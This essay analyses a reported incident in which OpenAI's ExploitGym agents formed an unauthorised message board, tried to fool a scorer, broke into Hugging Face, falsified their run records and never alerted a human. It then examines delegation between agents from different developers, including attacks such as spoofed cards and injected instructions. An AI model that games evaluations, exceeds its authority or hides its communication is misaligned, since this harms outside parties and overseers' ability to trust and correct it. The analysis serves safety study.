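The agents were working on ExploitGym, a security benchmark. In each task, an agent gets software with a known vulnerability and must use that vulnerability to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. Most of those later involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

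Some ExploitGym tasks are impossible, because the vulnerability can't reveal the flag. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

The agents all used one internal service that supplied software packages, and they could notice one another's activity through it. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task used the service to leave a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

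The agents had a good reason to form large teams. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they believed that the scorer would also read the record of each run and reject flags obtained in the wrong way. A method of fooling that check would help every agent with an impossible task, whereas a solution to one task would help only the few agents that shared it. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get past the check. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI wasn't running one, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed.

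The attack grew out of this project. Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, mainly to look for clues about the scorer. Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined in. Agents also tampered with the records of their own runs. About 7% of the transcripts Wijk and colleagues examined contained false entries, though all the false entries they found looked like small tests. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and a week later OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were probably responsible.

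### Coordinators, recruiters and owners

On the morning of 9 July, a new agent with the same task as the board's first agent introduced itself. It had a much larger remaining budget, so the first agent gave it a file of notes and let it take over the research. The new agent became the board's main coordinator. It reasoned that it should build a way to delegate rather than handle everything itself, and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents.

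Wijk and colleagues estimate that the coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board during its active periods. Its share fell from close to 20% at first to about 5% by 11 July, as other coordinators became more active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed on parts of the work. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that traced back to the coordinator. The sample is small, so the true share of agents could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 48%.

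Even at its peak, the coordinator had much less control than Claude has over its subagents. Most assignments came from other agents, and the coordinator didn't lead the attack on Hugging Face. The board's first agent had started the search for access, and other agents took charge once the search succeeded. An automated analysis tagged all the reasons for joining given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Only 25 cited an assignment or a division of labour, while 97 cited information about the scorer or access to it. Most seem to have joined because the project looked useful.

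The coordinator appointed some agents with a long time left to run as recruiters. The recruiters looked for agents that were nearly out of budget and persuaded them to try risky experiments.

The agents also developed conventions for working together, which they followed unevenly.

| Convention | Purpose | A case where it worked badly |
| :- | :- | :- |
| HOLD | Ask others to leave something alone | An agent found that somebody had changed its files despite its HOLD |
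| VETO | Let others block a proposal | One agent allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, then went ahead |
| Owner | Make one agent responsible for a shared file or line of work | An owner stopped responding when its file disappeared |
| Mailbox | Keep an agent's messages apart from the crowded main board | Nobody wrote to the first one |
| Signed message | Prove which agent sent it | An agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature |

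The conventions worked best in the case of the missing file. A teammate had a spare copy but hesitated to use it, because only the owner was supposed to write to that location. The teammate looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when no one vetoed it. The owner later returned, thanked the teammate and promised to leave the file alone.

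Nobody at OpenAI set up these conventions. The agents may have drawn on what they had learned in training about how people run software projects, but they still had to get others to adopt each convention. Two agents came up with mailboxes, apparently without knowing of each other, and the idea spread only after others copied the second. Agents began signing messages on 13 July, after one accidentally impersonated another. By the end of that day, 19 agents had posted the keys needed to check their signatures. Later agents found the board and took up the practice too, so a convention could outlast the agents that started it.

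Wijk and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. They think that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone, but the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period studied. No one ran the same number of agents without a board for comparison.

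### Risking a task for the group

Unlike a Claude Code subagent, each ExploitGym agent had its own task, which could conflict with the group's work. Some experiments could crash the agent that ran them, and others produced results only after that agent had finished, too late to help it. Several agents volunteered to run them anyway. One announced an early experiment and never reported back, and the others soon warned everyone not to repeat it.

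Recruiters put pressure on agents that hesitated. One agent had promised to run an experiment that would probably ruin its chances, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told the first that it had nothing to lose, because it had already seen its flag and the scorer would fail it, and that the result could save hundreds of others. The message ended with "please honor commit". The reluctant agent decided to run the experiment, but Wijk and colleagues aren't sure that it did.

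Agents that made these apparently altruistic sacrifices often judged that they had little to lose. One that had seen its flag reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero." The agent that invented one type of experiment withdrew from it minutes before submitting its work because it decided that the risk to its own task outweighed the benefit. But agents also often shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and Wijk and colleagues saw no sign of agents leaving the general work to others so that they could concentrate on their own tasks.

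### One refusal and one veto

Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but few of them stopped. Wijk and colleagues describe one that refused to take part after concluding that another agent had uploaded malicious material. A second agent continued the attack but decided not to use a credential that could have shut down some of Hugging Face's machines.

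The veto system also stopped one plan on ethical grounds. An agent asked the board for consent to email a real researcher and request access to a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first one obeyed. The veto apparently came from the same agent whose discoveries had opened the attack on Hugging Face.

No agent alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered it. Some thought reporting wasn't their job or saw no way to do it, and others treated the board as the proper authority. The agents in Avalon-M1 also reported fewer problems to people as training went on, but neither investigation establishes why.

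### How much six days could establish

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading. Their analysis agents often managed large trees of subagents themselves.

These agents made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues warn that the summaries may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the group was. Sol was also one of the two models involved in the incident, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. The message count is more reliable than the stories about particular agents because it comes from a copy of the board itself.

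OpenAI also limited the scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked for an analysis of only 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give the official start as 26 June, but nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI could remove confidential details, though the investigators say any important removals are marked. They couldn't test the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it. How training had produced the behaviour was outside their remit, and the evidence on this comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

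### Directing agents without spawning them

The coordinator directed agents that it had not started. OpenAI's researchers had launched them, chosen their models and set their first instructions and budgets. A limit on how many subagents an agent can spawn would therefore have made no difference.

It also had less authority than a lead agent usually has, because it had to persuade agents that already had instructions from OpenAI, and it had no official power over those that ignored it. Many cooperated anyway, and Wijk and colleagues suggest they may have taken requests on the board as instructions. One researcher told the team this could be because OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases.

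The incident is strong evidence that models can combine in a way that no person chose. It doesn't fit the weaker version of the deliberate-assembly view, in which people choose the system that then combines the services, because OpenAI had chosen to keep the agents apart. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists communication "through unauthorized channels" among the things the models did wrong.

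The agents were mostly trying to pass the tests that OpenAI had given them, although by means that OpenAI had forbidden, and the group doesn't seem to have had open-ended goals of its own. About two thirds of the 100 agents in the motive analysis also showed an interest in credentials or shared infrastructure that went beyond any single task. People worry about this sort of subgoal in more capable agents, but here it still served the effort to get a passing score.

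### Accident or result of training?

OpenAI's technical report supports two explanations, the first being that the coordination emerged by accident. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that kept trying for a long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their goal. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board, and OpenAI had given some of them far larger budgets than its products allow. If this explanation is right, OpenAI could prevent a repeat by fixing the tasks and separating the agents properly.

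The other explanation is that the agents did what training had taught them to do. OpenAI had trained the research model for persistence and for collaboration with other agents. Its leading models learn to start a small number of subagents and exchange information with them through an official tool. OpenAI found that in rare cases during training, agents had also used improvised channels when this tool was switched off, and that training had reinforced the habit. In one training run, the rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to share, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the habit began when agents generalised from using the official tool.

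The earlier history makes a pure accident less likely. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note in the same internal service asking for a missing file, and other agents soon found it and began leaving their own. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several such signs. On 27 June, for example, staff linked suspicious activity to an improvised message board but advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

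OpenAI then rebuilt the service on 6 July, which it says erased the old messages. Within about two days, agents had started two new boards, and the agent that started the second didn't know about the first. With the old messages gone, these agents can't simply have copied what earlier agents had left. Something in the models or their situation made a board likely to form, but we can't tell which from the rebuild, because it left both the research model's training and the impossible tasks in place.

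The two explanations are compatible. Training could have made the agents ready to work with strangers, and the impossible tasks could have given them a reason to do it. OpenAI's choice of budgets probably also influenced which roles the agents took. The main coordinator took over because it had plenty of budget left, and recruiters looked for agents that had almost none. OpenAI had varied the budgets to measure what its models could do, not to create managers and test subjects.

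An experiment could separate the two causes. OpenAI could train two versions of a model that differ only in whether they learn to collaborate, and give each version both possible and impossible tasks. The tasks would have to be harmless, and the agents would share storage in an environment sealed off from the internet.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
| :- | :- |
| Both versions form boards, but only when tasks are impossible | The faulty tasks |
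| Only the version with collaboration training forms boards, even on possible tasks | Training |
| Only that version forms boards, and only when tasks are impossible | A combination of the two |

A third version could learn to use the official tool but lose reward whenever it used an improvised channel. If it still formed boards, training with the tool might be enough to produce the habit. Testing copies of the research model saved at different points in training would show when the habit appeared, if OpenAI still has copies from before May.

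GPT-5.6 Sol offers a partial comparison because it joined the same board but wasn't the research model. Sol made up 5% of the agents involved, but that share is hard to interpret without knowing how many Sol agents OpenAI launched. If Sol also made up 5% of the agents that could have joined, it was as likely to take part as the other agents.

These tests would explain why agents formed a board, but how they organised themselves on it needs a separate test. Researchers could repeat the run several times and shuffle the budgets among the tasks. If agents with large budgets became coordinators every time, OpenAI's settings would account for part of the hierarchy. If coordinators appeared even when every agent had the same budget, the hierarchy would more likely come from habits the model had learned.

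## Delegation between agents of different developers

OpenAI's agents improvised their own channel in July, and software firms are now building official ones that let one firm's agent hand work to another's. The two agents may never have interacted before, and the limits one developer sets in its own product don't apply in the other's.

Two open standards cover the main cases. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is for handing a task to another agent, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is for using a tool or data source.

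### Opening a task with another firm's agent

Suppose a user asks an assistant, agent A, to book a trip to a conference in Boston. A's developer doesn't sell travel, so A looks for an agent that does. Under A2A, a travel-booking agent, B, publishes an agent card, usually at a fixed location on its developer's website. The card lists B's skills, the addresses where it takes requests, and how callers must prove who they are. It describes each skill in ordinary language, with tags and examples. A2A has no shared vocabulary for skills, so unless A's developer has written its own rules for choosing agents, A's model must judge from this text whether B suits the job.

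Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, A then sends B a message describing the trip. B can answer immediately or open a task and return an identifier for it. B can pause the task to ask for information, such as the departure city, or for authorization. The task ends when B marks it completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. A can check the task's status periodically, keep a connection open for updates, or give B an address to send them to. A can also ask B to cancel the task, but cancellation isn't guaranteed. A finished task accepts no more messages, so any later change needs a new task.

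A sees the status of the task and whatever B produces, but not B's model, tools, memory or plan. The specification calls this opaque execution. It lets agents cooperate even if their developers built them in different ways. B's developer may also have commercial reasons to hide its methods and suppliers. But A can't tell whether B did the work itself or started fifty subagents, because an A2A task has no standard field for reporting them.

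According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), Google published the protocol in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host of open software projects, that June. IBM merged a competing protocol into it in August. Version 1.0 followed in March 2026, and in August the project joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation also oversees. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* reports growing use by businesses. But an organisation can support a standard without sending any tasks through it, so the number of supporting organisations is a poor guide to how often agents from different firms work together.

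### What a tool server may ask for

Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024. A company that wants agents to use its product runs an MCP server, which offers tools and data in a standard format. Agent A could read the user's calendar through a server with a tool that lists appointments.

Servers can also make their own requests. Under the previous revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), a server could request more information from the user, request which files it should work in, or have the agent's model generate text for it. The last request, called sampling, let a tool use a language model without having its own.

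The Model Context Protocol's revision of 28 July 2026 deprecated sampling and the requests about files. New servers that need a model have to call a provider directly. According to the protocol's changelog (2026), a server that needs information now returns a result marked "input required", and the agent's software repeats the request with the answer. The protocol's *client concepts* forbids servers from asking for passwords or payment details in a form. The user has to enter those on a separate page, where the agent's model can't read them.

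Ending sampling also reduces what A's developer can observe, because sampling requests passed through A's software and a server's calls to its own model do not. The server could run a lead agent with dozens of subagents behind what looks to A like a single tool, so A may be delegating to other agents even when it appears to connect only to tools.

*MCP 2026-07-28*, by the consultancy noze, cites half a billion downloads of MCP's software kits. Automated systems often download the same software many times, so the figure doesn't show how many firms use MCP.

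### Who knows what on a 200-dollar trip

The user lets A read the calendar and spend up to 200 dollars. A finds two free days, sends B the travel times and a budget of 180 dollars, and keeps 20 for a taxi. B starts one subagent to search for trains, another to search for hotels, and a third to pay.

| Party | What it knows | What it should be able to do |
| :- | :- | :- |
| User | The purpose of the trip, the calendar and the budget | Grant and withdraw permission |
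| Agent A | The calendar, the budget, B's card and the status of B's task | Read the calendar and spend up to 200 dollars |
| Agent B | The traveller's name, the travel times and its own budget | Spend up to 180 dollars on a train and a hotel |
| B's search subagents | The times and a price limit | Search |
| B's payment subagent | The chosen bookings and their prices | Pay those sellers those amounts once |

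The user may never learn that B exists, and A may never receive a count of the subagents B used. B has only the calendar information that A selected and passed on.

Authority should shrink at each step. If $P$ is the set of things that a party may do, then

$$P_{\text{subagent}} \subseteq P_B \subseteq P_A \subseteq P_{\text{user}}$$

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), calls this privilege attenuation. An agent should pass on only the permissions the subtask needs, so that a failure at the end of the chain stays small. If a malicious hotel website takes control of B's search subagent, the subagent still can't spend any money.

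Money needs a further rule, because several agents may draw on the same budget. If an agent has $b$ dollars left and allows subagent $i$ to spend $b_i$, then

$$\sum_i b_i \le b$$

### How authority widens by mistake

B could break the second rule without breaking the first. If it starts four payment subagents and gives each its own limit of 180 dollars, no subagent has more authority than B, but together they can spend 720 dollars.

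Timing can cause the same problem even with a shared budget. One subagent checks the balance, sees 180 dollars and buys a train ticket for 110. Another checks at the same moment, also sees 180, and books a hotel for 90. Each purchase is within the balance, but B has spent 200 dollars in total. The protocol in *Provable Authority (2026)* guards against this by reserving the money against both a per-purchase limit and a total limit before it issues a single-use payment credential.

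A might also send B the calendar credential when B needs only the travel times. Tomašev and colleagues warn that MCP itself has no way to restrict a tool to, say, read-only use, so a shared credential could let B and its subagents read every appointment, and perhaps change some. The user can cancel the credential later, but that doesn't undo the disclosure of, for example, a medical appointment to B's developer.

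A third mistake comes from B's own permissions. B's developer may have an account with a hotel chain that lets B book rooms at any price. If B uses that account just because A asks, the user gains authority that nobody granted them. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem. B should do only what both its own permissions and A's allow.

Approvals can also be too broad. Suppose the only train costs 210 dollars. B pauses its task for authorization, A pauses its own, and the request reaches the user, who approves it. A2A specifies how the request travels but, as AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains, doesn't define what the approval covers, how long it lasts or how the user can withdraw it. Under the A2A specification, agents should not assume that an approval covers later messages, but a careless developer might still treat approval of one expensive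 ticket as permission to exceed the budget for the whole trip.

Part of the difficulty is that an A2A request has no field for the requested operation, so B has to infer it from ordinary text. AGNTCY, a project begun at Cisco to help agents find, identify and communicate with one another, suggests an optional field in which A declares the operation. B would have to treat the declaration only as a further restriction, because if B took it as proof of permission, A could authorize an operation by declaring it.

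### Carrying the limits along the chain

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents (2025)* builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind many "sign in with" buttons. It adds credentials for agents, so that a website can check whom an agent acts for and what that person has allowed it to do. It also proposes a way to turn permissions written in ordinary language into access rules that people can audit.

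Later proposals add finer limits. In an example from *Who is the 'I' in AI? (2026)*, Alice signs a credential that lets an agent trade up to 50,000 dollars between two set times. The credential expires automatically, and she can revoke it early. *Overlaying Governance (2026)* includes permissions that apply only under certain conditions, that need several people's approval, or that agents can pass on only a fixed number of times.

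Tomašev and colleagues suggest tokens that any holder can restrict further but nobody can loosen. They could base these on Macaroons, a design from 2014. The service that holds the money has a secret key $k$ and signs the first token. Each new restriction $c_i$ produces a new signature from the previous one:

$$s_0 = H(k, \text{identifier}), \qquad s_i = H(s_{i-1}, c_i)$$

The function $H$ is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. A receives a token limited to 200 dollars, adds "at most 180 dollars" and "travel only", and sends B the restrictions with only the latest signature. B can add "this hotel only" for its payment subagent. To remove A's restrictions, B would need an earlier signature, which it never received and can't calculate. The service, which has $k$, recomputes the signatures and refuses any payment that breaks a restriction.

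However, B can give copies of the same token to four subagents, and each copy is valid for up to 180 dollars. The service still has to keep a running total, because even a well-designed token can't enforce the whole budget alone.

Payment firms are developing their own standards. Google's Agent Payments Protocol has users sign mandates that authorize an agent to spend, which limits how much a failed task can cost them. Tomašev and colleagues point out that the protocol can't check whether the agent did the work properly and has no built-in way to take back a payment.

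Much of the technology for delegation between different developers' agents isn't ready to use. AGNTCY's system can already restrict which tools an agent may call and require a person's approval, but permissions tied to a single A2A task were still being designed in August 2026. *OpenA2A Agent Authorization Protocol (AAP)* (Fane, 2026) proposes a standard that would do for agents what OAuth does for web applications, but the standard is still a draft.

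### Who checks the last agent

Suppose B passes the hotel booking to agent C, which belongs to a third firm. A has no agreement with C and may not know about it. Tomašev and colleagues propose that B check C's work and send A a signed report on it. A then checks B's own work and whether B verified C's properly. This is only as reliable as B's checking, so they suggest that an independent body certify B's checking process.

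Liability would follow the contracts. If C books the wrong night and the user loses 90 dollars, A's developer would claim the loss from B's developer, which would claim it from C's. B's developer couldn't avoid liability by blaming C's. B's own subagents don't add another party to these claims, because B's developer runs them.

The longer the delegation chain, the harder it is for the user to find out what went wrong. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the user for new authority. A developer that had to guarantee the work of every agent below its own would have reason to limit their number. But if the agents stop too often, the user may start approving requests without reading them.

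Tomašev and colleagues also want agents to delegate only work that somebody can check precisely, and to split a task further until that is possible. B's train booking is easy to check because A can compare the date, route and price with its request. A request for "a pleasant hotel" would be harder to divide into parts that software can verify.

### Lost instructions and false cards

An instruction can also change as it passes along a chain of agents. Tomašev and colleagues worry that each agent will carry out or forward any request that doesn't break an explicit rule, so a small misunderstanding by the first agent could reach later ones unquestioned. They base this prediction on how models and human organisations behave, not on an experiment.

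Yang and Shi's customer-service team of agents gives some reason to worry that instructions will get lost in delegation, since its database agent often failed to carry out orders as written. Losses would compound over a chain of agents. If each handoff preserved an instruction 95% of the time, the instruction would survive four handoffs only 81% of the time. Researchers could measure this by asking for a refundable ticket, varying the number of agents and developers in the chain, and counting how often the last agent bought one.

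Ghumare describes two deliberate attacks that use agent cards. In one, an attacker copies a trusted card but changes the address, so that tasks go to the attacker's agent. In the other, the card's descriptions contain instructions meant for the model that reads them. A digital signature can show that nobody has altered a card, but A's developer still has to decide whether to trust the firm that signed it. Credentials sent inside the agents' messages are also vulnerable, because every agent along the way can read them.

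An attacker could also split a harmful project into requests that look innocent and send each one to a different developer's agent. The agents might then accept every request, even if all the developers have good safeguards.

Training agents to cooperate may make them easier to exploit. Understanding AI asks whether an outside agent could trick a model that has learned to work with its peers into working against its own user. The July agents accepted requests from strangers that were mostly copies of the same model, but a travel agent from another firm may have a commercial interest in persuading A to spend the full 200 dollars.

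### A composition with no single developer

Suppose A's product allows three levels of subagents and B's allows five. A subagent at A's lowest level can open a task with B, whose main agent starts counting from zero. B's lowest subagent is then nine levels below A's main agent, although neither product has exceeded its limit. If B sends part of the work back to A's product as a new task, the count starts again, and the two could go on delegating to each other. The limit on passing permissions in *Overlaying Governance* could prevent this only if every firm carried the same count forward and obeyed the limit.

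Nobody set overall limits on the number of agents, the total cost or the data they can reach, either. A's developer designed A and set limits for it. B's developer did the same for B and wrote its card. The organisations behind A2A agreed on the form of the messages the two agents exchange. The two developers may never have heard of each other before A's model read the card.

Delegation between agents of different developers is harder to fit into the deliberate-assembly view than delegation inside Claude Code, because Anthropic chose the system that makes Claude Code's teams, while no firm chose the combined system here. It also differs from the July incident, because both developers wanted their agents to accept outside connections, though they didn't decide which agents would combine.

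### The comparison with markets and the internet

Defenders of this arrangement can reply that people also built markets and the internet without a central designer. Someone who buys a train ticket online relies on a bank, a card network, a railway and several internet providers, and no one designed the whole system. Standards let these companies' systems communicate, contracts settle who pays when something goes wrong, and courts and regulators deal with much of the rest. Drexler also expected some services to coordinate others from many providers, so a network with no central designer is compatible with his model.

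The reply shows that a system can work well without a single designer. But A2A so far standardizes messages more than the terms of a deal. Tomašev and colleagues note that it has no structured way for two agents to agree on scope, cost and liability before work begins. A railway and a card network negotiate a contract once and use it for years, whereas agent A might find agent B, hire it and finish with it in a minute. Their developers could sign general agreements in advance, but they would give up some of the freedom to use agents they have never dealt with.

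Markets also need some limits that apply to everyone. After automated trading contributed to a sudden crash in US share prices in May 2010, regulators introduced rules that pause trading in a share when its price moves too fast. Tomašev and colleagues propose similar protections for agents. If an agent behaved suspiciously, the system would cancel its permissions throughout the chain of delegation. Payments and health data would require checks that no firm could skip to save money.

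Enforcing such rules would require authority over every firm in the chain. The Agentic AI Foundation can publish a standard way to count delegations, but a firm can ignore it. A national regulator can compel the firms in its own country, but booking a trip to Boston might involve a user in Paris, an assistant from California and a booking agent in Singapore.
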